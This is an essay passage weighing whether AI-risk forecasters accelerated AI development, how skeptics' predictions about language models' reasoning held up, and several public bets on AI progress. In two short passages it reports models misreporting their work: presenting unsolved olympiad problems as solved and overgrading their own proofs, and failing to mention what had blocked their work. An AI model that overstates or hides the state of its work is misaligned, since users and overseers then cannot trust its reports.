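Some critics accuse AI risk thinkers of helping to cause the race they warned about. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

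Henryaj, who has been part of the effective altruism movement since 2013, makes a more technical case. Christiano and Amodei, both early members of the movement, helped invent RLHF. People close to the movement also worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute and so made enormous training runs a safer investment. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for OpenAI's next language model, though many colleagues doubted it would work. He later left to found Anthropic. Henryaj compares these people with the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret until Germany seemed to be building a bomb. But henryaj argues that it isn't clear anyone else was spending millions on training language models.

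In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus instead blames predictions that AGI would arrive soon. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its developers free publicity by announcing that language models would soon change everything, and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He thinks this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed so hard when Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control.

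The usual reply is that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and henryaj concedes this. The history of GPT-2 gives the reply some support. Google researchers had already published the Transformer, and OpenAI noted in 2019 that others had also suggested performance would rise with more data and compute. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months later, other developers had published larger models. But they may have been following OpenAI's example, so this doesn't show they would have moved as fast without it. People who worried about AI probably sped up the development of language models somewhat, but nobody knows whether by months or by many years.

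Marcus's version is harder to support. Hegseth and the investors had other reasons for wanting the technology, including billions of dollars in revenue and a rivalry with China, and Marcus offers no evidence that they would have wanted it less if the warnings had been calmer. If he is right, though, the forecasters deserve less credit for correctly predicting a race, because a prediction that helps to bring about its own outcome is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the world.

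## Tests of the claim that language models cannot reason, plan or understand

Marcus's complaint about the forecasters assumes that language models are much weaker than they look. He and other skeptics have argued this since 2020, often with examples that people could try on later models. Some of their claims were only about the models of the day, while others were about any model built the same way, however large. A failure in 2020 is weak evidence about larger models, but a single later success can refute the claim that all of them will fail.

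### The octopus and the bear

The most sweeping claim came from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), who argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. A guest who says the room is cold, for example, may want the host to close the window. Training text contains expressions but not the intentions behind them, so they thought a model could not learn how the two are connected, however much text it processed.

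They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk easily. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being detected. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

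Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, and one of its answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" and got answers such as seven, six and ten. They wrote that this arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

That prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, correctly solved every two-digit addition problem in one test after seeing some worked examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice on how to use sticks against a bear, though that doesn't show whether they understand the advice in Bender and Koller's sense.

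### Knowledge that nobody writes down

LeCun doubted that machines could learn enough from text, but he supported learning by prediction. In *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called training machines to fill in missing information "our best shot" at intelligence and said that intelligence might be just statistics. But he thought people learn how the world works mostly by watching it. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows what happens to a car that goes off a cliff. A machine that learned by trial and error, with no model of the world, would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times before it learned to avoid it.

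Later in the interview, LeCun gave a simpler example. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. The prediction failed quickly. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, points out in his long essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. Most of GPT-4's training text dated from before the interview, so the model probably didn't learn the answer from people discussing LeCun's example. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but text-only models such as DeepSeek's R1 can answer the question too.

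LeCun seems to have underestimated how much a model can work out from facts that people mention in passing. Few writers explain what happens to a cup on a moving table, but many describe waiters carrying trays. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he supported his argument with an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that a language model receives. Reading that text would take a person 170,000 years. But most visual data is nearly identical to what came a moment before, and people who have been blind from birth also know what happens to objects on a moving table.

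A year earlier he had offered a mathematical argument in a lecture, which Demin summarizes in *Objective-Driven AI*. If each piece of text has a probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per thousand pieces, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 pieces has a chance of about 0.005%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models that reason at length often backtrack after a mistake, so the formula doesn't describe them.

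### Marcus on GPT-3 and GPT-4

In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published an article in MIT Technology Review listing mistakes GPT-3 had made. In one of their examples, a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that larger models were fixing most of the mistakes on Marcus's lists. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a bet he made about similar mistakes in image generators. Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes him as seeing no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus maintained that his and Davis's core claims still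 held after nearly two years and many larger models.

This is a reasonable position if the mistakes are symptoms of something deeper, but it means that fixing them can't count against him. He needed predictions that could fail, and he made seven in December 2022. Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, predicted that GPT-4 would:

1. make stupid errors that were hard to foresee
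2. reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world
3. often invent facts
4. produce output that programmers could not reliably connect to other software
5. fall short of general intelligence, and be unable to drive a car or guide a versatile robot without outside help
6. remain imperfectly aligned with human values
7. turn out to be at most part of the solution, because scaling alone would work only up to a point.

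GPT-4 fit most of this description when it appeared in March 2023. Marcus later wrote that the predictions had also largely held for every model released in 2024, though the seventh prediction was still pending. In 2025 he published nearly the same essay with the model's name changed, as he explains in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*.

Several of the predictions were easy to get right. The first, for example, required only that the model make a significant number of stupid errors, and he didn't say how many would be significant. The fourth, that programs wouldn't be able to use a model's output, was riskier and has held up worst, since companies now sell agents that spend hours operating other software. The second is harder to score because it covers three kinds of reasoning, and models have improved at them by very different amounts.

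### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who has worked on automated planning for decades, argued in a 2024 paper that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Part of his argument was that a model does about the same amount of work for each piece of text it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. Finding a plan usually requires a search that gets longer as the problem gets harder, so he reasoned that a model that answers immediately must be recalling something similar or guessing.

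His group had created a test called PlanBench. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, the model reads the rules for moving blocks and has to list the moves that turn one arrangement into another. It can pick up only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. A program checks every move. The disguised version has the same logic but misleading names, so the model "attacks" an object instead of picking up a block, and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on it. Conventional planning software does equally well on both versions because its method doesn't depend on what the names mean.

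GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but fewer than 5% of the disguised ones, which is good evidence that it depended on familiar words. In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 24% of problems that needed at least 20 moves, and it usually failed to identify problems that had no solution.

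*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Misleading names still hurt GPT-5's performance, but less than they had hurt that of earlier models.

Language models can therefore plan by the standard of Kambhampati's own test, though less reliably and at far greater expense than software built for planning. His explanation has held up better than his conclusion that they cannot plan. A model that can write as much as a problem requires before answering can do more work on harder problems, which removes the limit he described.

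### Puzzles with new rules

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that most tests of AI measured the wrong thing, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy one, every area enclosed by green squares turns yellow. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old solutions helps little.

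For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, even though models had become much larger in between. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt got GPT-4o to about 50% on a public set of the puzzles by having it write around 8,000 short programs for each one and selecting those that reproduced the examples. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set that OpenAI had not seen, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough.

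A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. People on a test panel had solved every puzzle, while the leading models scored below 5%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover both the rules and the goal, and they score better by using fewer moves. The leading models scored under 1% at launch.

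Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Some people accuse him of moving the goalposts, but that definition requires him to keep inventing such tasks, and the games also test something new, exploration. However, each version supports only a claim about the models available when it came out, and twice now a low starting score has been a poor indication of how long the puzzles would stay hard for AI.

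### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added discs. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in advance hardly helped.

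In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus connected the results to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks can generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but he expects more of a computer.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began partly as a joke by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author. It found a serious flaw in another of the puzzles, which involved ferrying people across a river. That puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that listing every move for a large tower would exceed the models' length limit. When he instead asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried wrote one that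 worked.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct. The objection about length explains only part of the collapse, because the moves for ten discs take roughly 10,000 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. The models of mid-2025 were bad at carrying out a long procedure step by step. But a model that can write a program to solve the puzzle has worked out the procedure, so Apple's results are much better evidence about how well models carry out long procedures than about how well they reason.

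### From olympiad proofs to the Riemann hypothesis

Most tests of mathematical ability check only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach through bad reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whole proofs. They gave the best available models the six problems from the 2025 US olympiad for school students within hours of the contest, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Two judges per problem, all with olympiad experience, graded each answer out of 7 points.

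Most models scored below 5% of the 42 available points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and the best model that Petrov and colleagues added later got 30%. Only one of the 168 solutions from seven weaker models was perfect. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved it. The models also graded poorly. For example, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

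Some failures came from training. Developers had rewarded models for putting a final answer in a box, because a program can easily check it. One model correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a problem's conditions, then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues suggested that existing training methods might not be enough for work that demands precise logic.

In July 2025, about four months after that olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points out of 42 and a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit and without using other software. The same month saw the launch of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, on which the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra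 had 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | about 34% (GPT-4) | 98% (o1-preview, 2024) |
| Disguised Blocksworld | under 5% (GPT-4) | 53% (o1-preview, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 88% (o3 preview, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) |
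| Olympiad proofs | mostly under 5% (US, spring 2025) | 83% (international, July 2025) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

In the fall of 2026, AI systems began to settle famous questions that, unlike contest problems, had no known solutions. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a result that an internal Anthropic model had found. Part of the result is a faster method for finding the shortest routes between every pair of *n* places. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps, and computer scientists had built a theory on the assumption that no method could get the exponent below 3. The new method lowers it to 2.9995. This improvement is useless in practice, but it is hard to reconcile with Marcus's description of GPT-4 as a "turbocharged pastiche generator",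 if he meant it to apply to later models too, because a system that only recombined what experts had written would have repeated their assumption.

Other results followed within weeks. OpenAI published AI-generated methods for multiplying integers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, which was widely believed to be the minimum, according to a note by the mathematician David Harvey. OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), a committee including Douglas and Gross accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relied on. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, using a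 system that found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. Below a trillion, where there are about 38 billion primes, the estimate can be off by at most about a million. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude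 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a more general result and checked a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

By LeCun's formula, a proof of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of being correct, even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Lean prevents errors from accumulating because it rejects a faulty line, and the model can then try again. If nine out of ten attempts at a line succeed, the model needs an average of about 1.1 attempts per line, however long the proof is.

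In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that the conversation about risk from AGI would become relevant only if language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists. He saw no evidence of this except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding". Language models have since outcompeted human mathematicians, though with human help. Alpöge guided the approach, but he told Mowshowitz that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Gebru and Bender complained that the summer's results were less novel than they looked. That may be true of some results, but the complaint is hard to apply to the solution of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

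### Whether these are the systems the skeptics doubted

Many skeptics answer that their claims were about a different kind of system. In a 2026 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader agreed that language models are intrinsically limited but thought that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". Developers have added reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and tools, and each changed the results above. But the leading models are still neural networks that produce text piece by piece, and their training still begins with predicting text. This defense therefore works much better for claims about what a model can learn from prediction alone than for claims about its basic design.

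Bender and Koller have the strongest defense, because in 2020 they defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text. They wrote that their argument did not cover systems that also learn from photographs or human-labeled examples. They also accepted that a suitably equipped system could learn some meaning from programs paired with tests that show what output each input should give. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics gives models similar information. This defense does not apply to their remark about three plus five, because GPT-3 was trained only to predict text.

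It also does little for LeCun, because he was objecting to the models' design. His "GPT-5000" could be as powerful as anyone liked, and his formula applied to any system that writes piece by piece. Marcus also objected to design. He called GPT-4's internal architecture problematic and said that trustworthy AI would need new architectures with "explicit knowledge and world models at their very core". A system without such an architecture found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though that doesn't make it trustworthy in other work.

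Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored about 25% at the US mathematical olympiad, also did badly when researchers at ETH Zurich tested it on the international olympiad problems. It scored 31%, even though they let it choose the best of 32 attempts. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had the same model repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. (An early version of their method included short hints on two of them.) The model's parameters had not changed, so it must already have had much of the ability when its single attempts scored poorly.

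Skeptics who say the additions made the difference deserve more credit if they named those additions beforehand. Kambhampati did so in a 2024 paper, where he recommended pairing a language model with a reliable external checker. The combination of Claude and Lean is an impressive example. But he had not expected o1-preview to do so well on his test without a checker. Chollet had long proposed combining neural networks with a search through possible programs, which is roughly what Greenblatt did with GPT-4o. Chollet also accepted the o3 results.

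Marcus's seventh prediction was also partly right. He expected developers to move within a decade from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques, including explicit tools for reasoning, and they did so in about two years. Lean is one such tool. He has since argued that models that run code vindicate his support for "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. But the models that won at the 2025 olympiad used no outside software, and the added structure and built-in knowledge he also expected have mattered much less.

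"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", a 2021 paper that introduced a set of competition problems, reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. It said that if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best score rose from about 7% at the time to 50% by June 2022. The model that reached 50% was larger, but Google had also trained it on more mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and taken the most common of many answers. Its success therefore doesn't refute the prediction that scale alone would be too slow.

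Aschenbrenner was one of the few people who predicted that modest additions would be enough. In June 2024, three months before o1-preview, he argued that models were "hobbled" by having to answer at once and without tools. He expected that removing these obstacles, along with further scaling, would turn chatbots into agents able to do a remote worker's job by about 2027. One commenter on *How did Leo do?*, a forum post that grades his forecasts, concluded that he had done "pretty darn well", while others disputed the verdict on open-source models. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until spring 2024, so he may have known more than the skeptics about what was coming.

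### Understanding that tests can't measure

Bender and Koller considered what it would mean if a machine trained only on text did something that seems to require understanding. Their example was software that learns to translate from separate texts in each language, without ever seeing a translation. If it became as accurate as software trained on translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding.

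Someone can say the same about the bear, the moving table and the Riemann hypothesis, but then the claim no longer predicts anything about what a model will do. It resembles the philosopher John Searle's argument from 1980, which Bender and Koller cite. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book, well enough to fool outsiders. No exam could show that Searle is wrong, since he assumes that the person passes. These tests also can't show whether a model has experiences.

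Neither side can therefore use the question of meaning to forecast abilities, though the question may still have substance. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to the word "just" in phrases such as "just pattern matching". It warns that such phrases lead people to believe, for instance, that models only memorize and never infer abstract rules, which is a factual claim that people can test.

Researchers can test part of this claim by looking inside a network. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from Othello games. The model formed an internal record of where the pieces were, and when the researchers altered that record, the model changed its moves to suit the altered board. A system trained only on text can therefore build a model of what the text describes, at least in a small and orderly world like a board game.

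The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, however, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a similar network to predict the orbits of planets. The network predicted them well, but the researchers' tests showed that it had not discovered the law of gravity. The forces implied by its predictions made no physical sense and varied from one set of solar systems to another. This supports Marcus's and LeCun's suspicion that a network can predict well with a bad model of the world. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which have learned Newton's laws from text and can apply them.

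### Doubts that the results of 2026 leave standing

Mathematics is an unusually favorable subject for AI because a computer can check the work. Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, and models still state falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) blames this partly on how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. A score that penalized confident errors, as the logarithmic score does, would remove that incentive. OpenAI reported a related fault in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

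Marcus's complaint about reliability also stands. METR's measure of coding ability requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is far too rarely for most jobs. People who give an AI a day's work may still have to check the result, which can take much of the time they hoped to save.

Language models are also weak at learning from experience. A company normally fixes a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model can pick up a new rule during a conversation but doesn't retain it afterward. A reader of Astral Codex Ten calculated that if an AI learned on the job a hundred times more slowly than a person, someone would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. Another reader thought that companies could build models that keep learning, but that they have little reason to because they replace each model within months. The results above don't refute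 LeCun's point that people need far fewer examples than models do.

The doubt about physical skill has changed least. Waymo had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020, so LeCun overstated this doubt in 2022 when he said there were no self-driving cars because machines need an enormous number of trials to learn. But Waymo's cars did need far more practice than a teenager does, along with detailed maps and expensive sensors. LeCun's own approach has had some success with a much easier problem than learning a physical skill such as catching a ball. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* describes V-JEPA, which learned from video to recognize physically implausible events, such as a ball vanishing, without any built-in knowledge of physics. This supports his view that machines can learn about the physical world by watching it.

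## Bets between people who disagreed about AI

Arguments about whether language models really plan or understand can go on indefinitely, because the two sides rarely agree beforehand on what would settle them. People who bet have to agree on the terms, a deadline and the odds. Suppose Dev bets $1 that a tunnel will open by June, and Ella bets $4 that it won't. On average, Dev gains only if the chance that it opens is above 20%, and Ella only if it is below. The bet shows which side of 20% each of them is on but not how far from it, since Ella may think the chance is 19% or one in a thousand.

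The economist Bryan Caplan has made many public bets and encourages others to do the same. One reader of his old blog at Econlib (2016) argued that public bets keep people from forgetting bad predictions. Another thought Caplan risked very little. Caplan has promised never to shame anyone who loses to him and presumably expects the same in return, so even a loss helps his reputation by making him look brave.

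### The Olympiad bet

After arguing about takeoff in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would settle soon. The best they found was whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. They staked only their credibility as forecasters.

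If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's penalty on the logarithmic score would be −log₂ 0.16, or 2.64 bits, and Christiano's would be −log₂ 0.08, or 3.64 bits. The difference is exactly one bit because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. If no AI won gold, the penalties would be −log₂ 0.84 and −log₂ 0.92, or 0.25 and 0.12 bits. Christiano would then lead by only about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought this outcome likely. Someone who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. The bet was still attractive to both, since each expected, by his own probabilities, to beat the other by about a twentieth of a bit.

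OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. An existing challenge for AI at the Olympiad also required developers to publish their program before the contest, and neither company had done so. But Yudkowsky had noticed that rule in 2021 and said he was predicting only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

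Christiano had said in advance that a loss would change his mind considerably, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also gave reasons not to read too much into the result. Neither man had worked on the subject or thought about it for more than a few hours. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in machines that prove theorems, so the bet was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in a crowded field. Christiano also suspected that most deep learning researchers would have gone higher than 16%, in which case Yudkowsky won one bit of evidence in his favor for a fairly ordinary opinion. One commenter suggested trusting Yudkowsky 1.05 times as much, rather than twice as much.

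Christiano did better on a narrower prediction. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, because a program can sometimes win gold by solving four or five easier ones. In 2025 no model solved the hardest problem, which was the sixth. Google's AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but that year the third problem was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky never gave a probability of his own, so nobody can calculate how many bits of evidence this result provides in Christiano's favor.

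Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. On his scale, the five problems that the models solved range from 5 to 25 points, and the sixth is a 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. The five solved problems were therefore too easy to show a new ability, and the sixth was too hard. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, though, since they had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in the five proofs.

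This argument rests on what people knew in the spring of 2025, but Christiano gave his 8% more than three years earlier, so it is a weak reason to discount Yudkowsky's bit. The easiness of the contest is a better reason, because the same models might have missed gold in a year with the usual two hard problems.

### Pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100, at even odds, about image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick separately, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world.

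They chose five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven sits on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

Alexander declared victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted three successes. Many readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran a company that labels data for AI developers, asked his staff to judge, and they accepted only one. The bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a robot farmer did not look much like a farmer and held a basketball that was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his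 claim. In January 2024, Chen's team gave a newer model two out of five, which infuriated traders on prediction markets, who had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%.

Later that year, Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, agreed that Alexander had won, as Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

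Vitor's side clearly lost. Some commenters had said that solving the problem would take a new paradigm beyond language models, but GPT-4o is a language model that also draws. Alexander's original forecast of a few months was too optimistic by Chen's standard, though, since models were still failing a year and a half later. GPT-4o also failed when he asked for a single picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

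### Economics exams

Caplan gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm in the winter of 2022–23, and it got a D. He reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan grades the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, according to the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*

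Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year and perhaps an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he concluded. He suspected that his blog post containing the answers had got into the training data, so he tried an exam from a new course. That April, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had got the top score.

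Caplan did not concede in 2023, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was making the eventual payment cheaper. By early 2025 traders put his chance at 7%, according to figures listed alongside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One of his readers identified the weakness in his reasoning, which is that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right 95% of the time but will miss every one that transforms the world.

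### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus's best-known bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks in December 2024. AI systems must:

- follow a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
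- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert published proofs into a form a computer can check
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber discoveries.

The last three tasks must involve little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten, so it must do at least one of those three.

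If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. On money alone, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought AI had more than a 91% chance of succeeding. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also asked readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

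The bet is still open in December 2026. In January 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AI systems had solved at most four of the bet's tasks, and possibly none.

The mathematical results of 2026 have improved Brundage's chances. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check, so converting existing proofs into that form looks within reach, though the proposed test requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different fields. One of the year's results might also count as a Nobel-caliber discovery if the judges decide that people helped little enough. Video games look less promising, because Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that models struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. The judges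 may take months to decide, so the result might not be known until 2028.

### People who conceded early

Before he bet against Caplan, Barnett had bet against rapid AI progress. In April 2022, he and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu read a claim that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they said this was much too high and offered to bet on a set of milestones. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, although the bet ran until 2026. Barnett admitted that he had chosen the milestones without thinking very carefully. He hadn't realized that he would lose if past trends merely continued.

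Then in March 2025 Besiroglu bet on faster progress too, staking $250 against $750 from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI could on its own produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt conceded in August 2026, soon after OpenAI announced new results on several old problems. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to very soon.

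Litt explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, models do excellent work in a small part of mathematics. They still lack many human skills but make up for this with superhuman abilities in other areas. Litt was wrong about the speed of progress, and the milestone he had chosen also meant less than he thought.

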